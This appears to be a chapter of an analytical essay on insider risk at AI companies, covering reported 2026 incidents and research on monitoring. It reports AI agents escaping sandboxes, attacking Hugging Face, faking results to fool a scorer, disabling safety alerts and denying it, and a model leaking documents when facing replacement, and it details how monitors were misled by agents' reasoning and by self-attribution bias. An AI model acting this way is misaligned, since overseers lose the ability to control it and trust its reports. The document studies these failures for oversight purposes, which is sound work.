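Reruns are much better evidence than the model's own explanation, but they have weaknesses. Slightly rewording a question changed the models' answers, and a model that misbehaved earlier in a transcript may simply continue.

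The July account suited Anthropic, since a wrongly configured test is less alarming than a model that persuades itself to attack. But Anthropic was probably more hasty than evasive. It says it wanted to publish quickly, and its July report included facts that didn't fit its explanation, such as Opus 4.7 continuing after it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic corrected itself within about two months, while the FBI kept to its theory about Brian Kelley for years.

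### When a monitor accepts the model's reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. In the Mythos 5 case, it flagged only around 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic concluded that the model's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed.

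Hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it, because the instructions, actions and results alone raised no alarm. A company could use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate if either raised an alarm, but it would then have more false alarms.

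After the first incidents, Anthropic built monitors to block attempts to leave a sandbox, and these reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built them with this kind of failure in mind, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

### Which agents deceived their company

Nobody noticed the misconduct in Anthropic's four cases, although the company found no attempt to hide evidence and the transcripts recorded what the models had done. The agents on the German wiki also posted in public. Reading more of the records, and reading them sooner, would have exposed these cases.

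The Hugging Face attack included some deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had created false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scoring program, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. The scoring program belonged to OpenAI, so this counts as deceiving the company, but there is little evidence that the agents were trying to fool its staff.

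The two accounts of these false entries seem to conflict. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but investigators who rely on transcripts need to know which record is reliable.

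A clearer case of deception came to light in October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied* reports that one agent, running on the model GPT Sol 6.1, had disabled automatic alerts. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, notes that the agents were doing routine coding, not hacking tests, and that the reason for their behaviour is still unknown. A false denial could be an error if the agent no longer had a record of what it had done. Either way, the company should check the settings rather than rely on the agent's answer.

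The UK AI Security Institute's test is better evidence of how models behave than of how well their developers monitor them, because the Institute was running the test and watching the agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its agents had also broken the rules on internet access, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes deception by agents from both companies and quotes the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks the problem may be hard to fix because it appears in the models of several developers.

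### An alert within 15 minutes

OpenAI's monitoring worked much better in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person. When it couldn't find the answer with its search tool, it got around its sandbox restrictions and asked a public chatbot. According to 男子ハック's *OpenAI、最先端AIの学習を再び停止 強化済みサンドボックスから外部接続* (2026), a monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the chatbot replied, and a staff member looked at it about three minutes later.

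An automatic system failed to shut down the training run, which continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Staff then stopped it by hand. The monitor had also rated the severity of earlier attempts by the same route too low. OpenAI paused some of the work on its most capable models for the second time in about three months because its security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

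Even so, it was a large improvement. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went from running their first commands on one part of the system to having high-level access across several others in less than 13 hours. Stopping them within three hours would have prevented much of that. The June alert also came quickly, about a day after agents took administrator control of the software store, but the staff on call let the test continue. In September people took the alert seriously, but the shutdown system failed. A faster monitor wouldn't have fixed either the staff's decision in June or the shutdown failure in September.

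OpenAI now publishes reports on such incidents, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. The number of reported incidents may therefore rise because companies are looking harder for them and disclosing more, even if agents are behaving no worse.

### Missing safeguards on internal use

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thinks this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but Gioino (2026) notes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan didn't point to a specific case.

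The companies' reports support him on tests and research. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face without the safeguards it uses for customers. It had monitored the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but had paid less attention to research work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the filters it uses on its public models. Those filters would have blocked the first three incidents. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

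It makes sense to remove some safeguards during these tests, because a filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But a monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves its sandbox can stay on, because it doesn't interfere with the measurement. Both companies have now added more monitoring of this kind.

Chan's claim fits everyday coding less well. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and reviewed each within 30 minutes of its end. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, led to alerts of moderate severity, and no real session triggered the most serious kind. OpenAI was therefore monitoring this work, but the absence of serious alerts means little without an estimate of how much serious misbehavior the monitoring catches. The agents that weakened their own monitoring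 were doing everyday coding.

Monitoring can also fail when people don't believe a correct warning. Anthropic uses automated checks to find training exercises that reward a model for cheating, and it suspects such exercises contributed to its incidents. In some cases, the checks correctly flagged a flawed exercise, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm and the exercise stayed in use.

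## What happens when a model judges its own work

When Anthropic searched its records for misconduct by Claude, it used Claude as the reviewer. Anthropic often has Claude review transcripts, and its automated audits of new models rely on Claude models to judge them accurately. By April 2026 it was also testing new models against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as closer to its actual internal monitoring.

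Companies have good reasons to let a model judge its own work. People can't read millions of transcripts, and a company's newest model is often the most capable reader it has. Using its own model also keeps confidential records in-house. It takes even less work and computation to ask the agent itself, at the end of a task, whether what it did was safe or correct. The developer only has to write one more question, and the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. Some coding agents already review their own changes before anyone adds them to a product.

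The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the forecaster Peter Wildeford was concerned that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it.

When an accounts office audits its own books, its staff may go easy on themselves, and they may not know that one of their habits is wrong. The second problem clearly applies to models. If a model writes insecure code because it never learned that a certain command is dangerous, a second copy won't object to the command either. Experiments show that models also go easy on themselves, even though a copy of a model has no bonus or reputation to protect, at least when they are asked to judge their work in the same conversation in which they produced it.

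### The same action in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. A conversation with a model consists of turns, some written by the user and some by the model. The researchers asked for ratings in three ways:

- In a fresh conversation, the user's message contains the action and asks the model to rate it.
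- In the "previous turn" format, the action stands in the model's own last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the "same turn" format, the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action is presented as its own. The action doesn't change, so its quality can't explain the difference. A general tendency to believe what it reads can't explain it either, because that should make the model lenient wherever the action appears.

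| Task | What happened | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | The model wrote a patch for a real fault | Whether the patch was correct, which the software's own tests could settle |
| Unsafe code | Planted comments asked for an insecure patch, and the model complied | The security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| Using a computer | The researchers supplied 200 situations, half of them with phishing or scam emails | The risk of an action the model hadn't produced |
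| Company email | The model, facing replacement, could leak confidential documents | The risk of the leak |

In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as the opposite. In an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that were forced to click a phishing link still rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

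Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating its own unsafe code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

Telling a model who wrote the code also made little difference. In a fresh conversation, the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the researchers named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. The large shifts came when the model had actually written the patch and the patch appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation. Removing the author's name therefore probably does little if a company still asks for the review in the same conversation.

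### How much worse the monitor becomes

The researchers measured the damage with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a better rating than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The National Research Council used the same measure as its accuracy index for the polygraph.

In the software repair task, AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, so the chance that a faulty patch outranked a working one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. It would have stayed the same if all the ratings had risen equally.

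Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches each follow a bell curve of the same width, and a company accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, so that the monitor wrongly rejects one good patch in 20. The hit rate then depends on AUROC as follows:

| AUROC | Share of bad patches the monitor rejects |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.92 | 63% |
| 0.89 | 54% |

In this case, when the monitor's AUROC falls by a tenth, to 0.89, it lets through about nine times as many bad patches. That makes it about as accurate as the polygraph in the National Research Council's example.

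### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. In the coding tasks, the bias was much weaker on such examples, and often absent. AUROC was 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented in Sonnet 4's own turn, but 0.92 or 0.89 when GPT-5 rated its own patches. GPT-5 also reached 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh conversation, so it could evidently tell good patches from bad. The gap is therefore probably not just because Sonnet 4 is the better judge. When models rated one another's patches as well as their own, the shifts were largest for their own.

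If a developer tests the monitor on somebody else's code and it rejects 95% of bad patches, the developer would expect the same rate when the monitor reviews its own code, but it might reject only 54%. The developer might not notice the mistake for a long time, because bad patches that the monitor misses go uncounted, as do insiders whose deception nobody detects.

The simplest fix is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask the model to judge it there. In a discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers posted results for the coding task in which models reviewing code in a new conversation were hardly more lenient to their own patches than to those of other models. But the discussion also noted that some developers train models to "confess" misconduct when asked about it afterwards, and this use depends on asking in the same conversation, where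 the bias is a risk.

A monitor that starts in a fresh conversation can still be misled by what it reads in the transcript. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's monitor was separate from the agent, but it still accepted the agent's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over alternatives. Asked to choose the best of five summaries, a model might pick the one it wrote. That choice can be fair, since a strong model's summary may be the best. A test of self-preference therefore has to account for quality. A test of self-attribution bias avoids this problem because the model judges the same action twice, once presented as its own and once not.

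In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models judge summaries. All three favoured their own summaries most strongly when comparing them with summaries written by people, which they could also most easily tell from their own. GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own summaries than the two weaker models were at recognising theirs. Models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more.

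That link suggests that recognition causes the preference, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other explanations. Models may rate predictable text more highly, and a model's own text is more predictable to it than anyone else's. Judges are also unsure about hard questions, and one group of researchers attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

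Chae and colleagues then removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then judged one another's selections without knowing who had made them. The models had distinct tastes, so a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the others'. But this preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections far above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections that highly.

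A test on medical answers suggests the opposite. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. This design also holds the answer fixed, but it uses the outside models' rankings as the standard, and those models may undervalue some answers. Both results could be right if models respond to something in the wording of a full answer that a list of story elements doesn't contain. If so, hiding names will do little to reduce bias in a monitor that reads an agent's prose.

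### Bias towards related models

Companies often use an older or smaller model to judge a new one from the same developer, so a bias towards models in the same family matters too. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but they could change a ranking when all the models scored well. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of the 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with another Qwen-based model, the judge favoured the other model.

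In the medical test, judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers. But the family's answers included the judge's own, which might account for the whole preference for the family.

Some evidence also goes against family bias. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen monitors read accounts that a Qwen model had written. They did no better than a DeepSeek monitor reading the same accounts, even when the monitor and the writer were the same model. But this test measured accuracy, and a monitor that is equally accurate on average could still be more forgiving of misconduct.

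A judge from a different developer may not be independent either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them. Two companies that train on much of the same text may produce models with many of the same habits, so a company choosing an outside reviewer should check whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the model it will judge.

### Errors a model misses in its own text

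A model may also fail to correct an error in its own output that it would catch in someone else's text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle the same mistakes in both settings, and most models corrected fewer of their own. The paper calls this shortfall a blind spot and puts it at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers forced a model to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", it corrected more of its mistakes. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed, but something about where the error appeared kept it from using that knowledge.

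Self-reports can also rank models in the wrong order. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had twelve models draw conclusions about users and then report how many of those conclusions went too far. Qwen3-8B reported the fewest, 13%, but an outside judge gave it the highest figure, 48.7%. Across the twelve, models that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them (a correlation of −0.60), but with so few models the true relationship could be close to zero. One likely reason is that some models apply stricter standards for what counts as a problem. A company that ranked its models by their own reports could then put the most trust in the model that goes too far most often.

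### Do newer models do this?

Khullar and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on the newer models. In the closest tests, researchers change only what they tell the judge about who wrote the work.

Anthropic tests its own models for favouritism towards Claude. A small Claude model produces transcripts, some of which show misconduct such as misleading a user. The model being tested grades each transcript for safety, and Anthropic tells it either that the agent was Claude or that it was another company's model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported measurable favouritism in Claude Haiku 4.5, but less than 0.2 points out of ten in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since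 Opus 4.7 with a clear bias of this kind, of about 0.1 points.

Chae and colleagues found a larger effect. Calling a selection of story elements "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of its actual source, and this held for all ten judges. For research proposals, the labels raised scores for novelty but lowered those for feasibility. Story elements have no right answer, so a label may affect their scores more than it affects a judgement about whether code works. The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is also small, since a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the seven-point scale and their half a point is 5% of theirs.

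None of these tests puts the action in the model's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the large effects. Anthropic's low figures are therefore reassuring about a separate Claude monitor that knows it is reading Claude's work, but we can infer little from them about an agent answering a follow-up question about what it just did.

The original experiment was limited to short tasks, while real agents may work for hours and lose parts of the conversation. The effect also varied by task and model. When the researchers presented ready-made essays as the model's own, seven of the ten models rated them more harshly on average, Gemma 3 by 2.4 points. This may be because the models hadn't written the essays, but the results don't justify assuming that every model rates its own work more generously on every task.

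### Does the likeness to people explain it?

Khullar and colleagues compare their finding with commitment bias, in which people put more money into a failing project because they started it. One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought the models were successfully simulating a human weakness. The resemblance helps predict where trouble will occur, since authors often miss mistakes in their own writing, which gives us reason to suspect self-review in models too. It is much weaker evidence about what causes the problem in models.

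A manager who hired a dishonest salesman has a reputation to lose, but nothing in these experiments gave the model a comparable stake. If something like pride affected a model's judgment, telling it that it had written the code should have made a large difference, and in the coding task it made very little. The effect of labels on story elements fits the human comparison better.

More mundane causes could produce the same pattern. *Self-Correction Bench* links the blind spot to training text in which writers seldom stop to correct themselves, so a model that has just made a mistake carries on as that text usually does. Developers also train models to behave consistently, and it would be inconsistent for a model to take an action and then call it reckless. The model's written reasons for acting can't fully explain the bias, because it remained in cases where the researchers had removed those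 reasons. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

They think it very unlikely that the models were scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. A scheming monitor might let off other copies of itself, and from outside this would look much like self-attribution bias. A company that finds its monitor excusing its own model therefore can't conclude that the monitor is scheming, and the monitor may still be lenient even if the company has ruled scheming out. Moving the action to a fresh conversation can help distinguish the two, because self-attribution bias should mostly disappear there, while a monitor that was protecting its copies would continue to do so wherever it recognised them.

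## How AI companies watch, and hear, their own staff

The people who build and monitor AI models are insiders too. A company has to catch the few who steal its technology or sabotage its work, but it also has to listen to employees who think it is misleading the public or itself. One security office may handle both jobs, and the two can conflict. An engineer who copies test results to show a regulator leaves much the same log entries as one who copies them for a competitor.

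### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over almost a year, starting on 21 May 2022. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded another Chinese company, and he did not tell Google about either one.

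Google logged file transfers, restricted some sensitive documents to staff who needed them, and limited network access for employees travelling to China. It also compared badge scans with login locations to flag employees who seemed to be in two places at once. Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting material from the documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them.

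On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, this time from China, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. That same day, someone scanned his badge at his US office to make it look as if he were there. That person was a former intern of his, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

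Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had given a public talk in Beijing pitching his company to investors. It searched its records of his network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one. On 8 December the company already knew that he had sent confidential files to a personal account, and checking for earlier uploads would have taken little effort. Its investigators seem to have relied on his word, much as Société Générale's staff relied on Jérôme Kerviel's.

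The controls may also have been looser in practice than on paper. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential files incoherently. In January 2026 the jury still convicted him of stealing trade secrets, which required it to find that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them.

The jury also convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, but the judge threw those out in August for lack of evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

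The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful thief could probably go unnoticed for longer than the 19 months this one did.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had access to all parts of its technology. In June and July 2025 he sold about $7 million of his shares. xAI helped arrange the sales, the second partly to keep him at the company. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he copied trade secrets to his own storage after renaming and compressing the files. It alleges that he also deleted system logs. He resigned on 28 July, having accepted a job at OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, although xAI says Li admitted the theft in writing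 with his lawyer present.

xAI found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect data leaving the company. Its other controls included background checks, security training and a dedicated security team. Seventeen days is very fast compared with 19 months, but Li had already left by then. Speed also matters more for files than for money, because a thief can pass on a copy within minutes and the company can't be sure of getting every copy back. According to xAI, Li changed the password to the most important account on the day it confronted him, and later said he couldn't remember the new one.

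Like Ding, Li signed a statement that he had kept nothing. xAI says it let him leave without further investigation because it trusted him as an early employee. It had a legal reason to stress this, since it was suing him for fraud and had to show that it had relied on his false promises. Still, a company would plausibly check one of its first engineers less closely than a recent hire.

A signed statement is very weak evidence of honesty, because thieves also have good reason to sign. If 99% of honest departing employees and 95% of thieves sign, a signature raises the odds that the signer is honest by only about 4%. The statement is mainly useful in court after a theft.

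xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging the theft. A judge dismissed that case in February 2026 and again in June. She found that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

### What the public record leaves out

Both of these cases concern theft. The best-known sabotage case happened at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It gave few details and said online reports of the damage were exaggerated.

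Ding's case became public because prosecutors charged him, and Li's because xAI sued. If a company quietly dismisses a thief, outsiders probably never hear about it. So outsiders can't calculate how often AI companies' staff steal or sabotage, or how long the companies usually take to find out. Two detection times, 17 days and 19 months, are too far apart to give a useful average.

Published work on insider controls is also getting old. The research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. RAND described 38 ways of attacking them and recommended storing them on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and setting up insider threat programmes. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second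 person must approve some kinds of access. But the security standard Anthropic was applying explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered.

Both publications predate the incidents of 2026 and focus on model weights, but Ding took designs for chips and data-centre software. Restricting access works much better for weights than for design documents, because very few employees need to copy a model's weights, while thousands may need to read a design document.

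### How catching thieves can silence critics

The agreement xAI's employees sign covers any non-public information that a competitor could use against the company. Proof that its safety tests were inadequate could easily fit that description. But US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who doesn't know this may decide that keeping any evidence is too risky, especially after seeing the company sue a colleague for copying files.

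Frightened staff also make thieves harder to catch, because they stop reporting what they notice. Suppose log monitoring catches 20% of thieves and tips from colleagues independently catch 40%. Together they catch 52%. If the company then tightens monitoring so that it catches 30%, but staff become so wary of the security office that tips catch only 20%, the total falls to 44%. In Ding's case, the former intern who scanned his badge could have supplied such a tip. The intern may have known nothing about the files, but knew that Ding was pretending to be at work.

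When the same office receives complaints and investigates leaks, an employee who complains to it about a safety test becomes a likely suspect if the story later appears in the press. Staff can work this out, and people across the organisation may then stop raising concerns.

A company can reduce the conflict by sending complaints to someone who reports to the board and keeps the complainants' names from the leak investigators. But the investigators might then spend weeks investigating an employee who was collecting evidence for a legitimate complaint, because nobody was allowed to tell them about it. A thief might also file a complaint, hoping that any later investigation would look like retaliation.

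Retaliation is hard to prove for similar reasons. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he was about to give its leaders a presentation on safety. The timing somewhat supports his account, but a company may have other reasons for dismissing someone who has complained. xAI had sued Li weeks earlier. Nothing public connects the two cases, but employees considering speaking up would have known about the lawsuit.

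### The warnings of November 2026

Many staff have spoken up anyway, though often anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models were so powerful that many employees no longer thought anyone could release them safely. Some believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood what a release could mean feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said their executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

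The number of sources is very weak evidence of how common these views are. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people between them. A good reporter could find two dozen who thought their leaders were out of touch whether 5% of staff (500 people) or 60% held that view. People who talk to reporters aren't a random sample, and some of these sources worked outside the companies. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) described all of them as employees, which made the original report sound more like evidence of a staff revolt than it was.

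The sources' specific claims are more useful than the number of sources. Some said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for their monitors. The companies can check this against their own transcripts, regardless of who said it or why.

The leaders of these companies have heard the bad news. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research, quoting an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described warnings from inside the company that came only days after OpenAI's leaders had voiced similar fears. Leaders may still underrate the danger, or they may accept the staff's view of it and carry on because they expect competitors to do so. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, gave the second explanation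 when he said that people at the company understood the stakes but were "locked in a race".

These explanations call for different remedies. Better reporting channels could help if leaders underrate a risk, but would do little if leaders already agree with the report and feel unable to stop.

Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence than the promises because the company gave something up, though how much depends on how long the delay lasted.

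### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies have sometimes made it hard for former staff to speak out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the terms, including some documents that Altman had signed. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

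A threat to take away people's shares can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $1 million in shares who sees a 5% chance of losing them for speaking out faces an expected loss of $50,000, with no personal gain to offset it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement, said the shares he expected to lose were worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

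That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and set up anonymous channels for concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### What California's SB 53 protects

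California partly closed that gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI whose protections took effect on 1 January 2026. They came too late for Kim, whom xAI had dismissed in September 2025.

- **Who:** employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a developer of the most computationally expensive models. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law.
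- **What:** information that gives them reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- **To whom:** the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague covered by the law who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

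Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly updates to their officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to include that person in the quarterly updates. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

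Journalists aren't on the list of recipients, so SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee for talking to Axios. It also wouldn't necessarily protect an engineer who builds models and has no responsibility for safety incidents, even if the engineer took the same concern to the attorney general. A general complaint that executives are out of touch probably isn't specific enough to be protected.

SB 53 is stronger when a company misleads other people, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in a covered job who knows that a published safety claim is false can report it as a violation. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who thinks the leaders have sincerely fooled themselves therefore has a weaker case, unless the leaders had no reasonable grounds for their belief.

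## Which checks find insiders and what they cost

Whistleblower laws help people who already know about misconduct, but an institution also has to find misconduct that nobody has reported. A check is worth paying for only if it fixes a failing step, so an office where nobody reads the logs gains little from making them more detailed.

### A permanent unit to look for spies inside

DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, followed its 2003 report on Robert Hanssen with 21 recommendations. The first was to create a permanent unit at FBI headquarters solely to find out whether the bureau had a spy in it. The unit would work out how the FBI had lost sources and operations, and re-examine operations that had stopped producing for no clear reason. This mainly fixes the last step, settling on the right suspect. In the 1990s the FBI wouldn't look among its own staff without a lead to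 a particular employee, but a unit that assumes there may be a spy can start looking without such a lead.

The FBI had created such a unit in 2002, but also gave it two other programmes to run. According to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), these took up a lot of the unit's attention, and for several years the FBI rejected the idea that the unit should have no other duties. The resistance is understandable, because a unit that might find one spy in a decade looks idle most of the time, and other work seems more urgent. The FBI finally moved the two programmes elsewhere during the review. It also asked the CIA for an officer to help run the section that handles espionage cases, so that someone with no loyalty to the FBI would see the evidence.

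The unit still depended on other offices for information. DOJ OIG found no written rules for what they had to pass on, and thought the arrangement depended too much on the current managers getting along. A unit like this can also suspect innocent people because its job is to find spies, as Angleton's staff did. No public information shows how many spies the FBI's unit has caught or how many innocent people it has investigated, so the argument for having the unit is based on what happened without it.

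### Logs that somebody reads

Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine who had worked in the vice president's office, joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in July 2004. By September he was searching the bureau's case database, the same one Hanssen had used, for material on the Philippines, where he was born. He passed documents to current and former officials there.

On 5 November a colleague walked past Aragoncillo's desk and saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. His group worked on terrorism, so she reported it to the security officer that day. According to the officer's memo, she said people were more careful about such things after Hanssen. The officer doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and he thought a spy wouldn't be so open. He walked through the office a couple of times and saw nothing odd, but never considered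 checking the log of Aragoncillo's searches.

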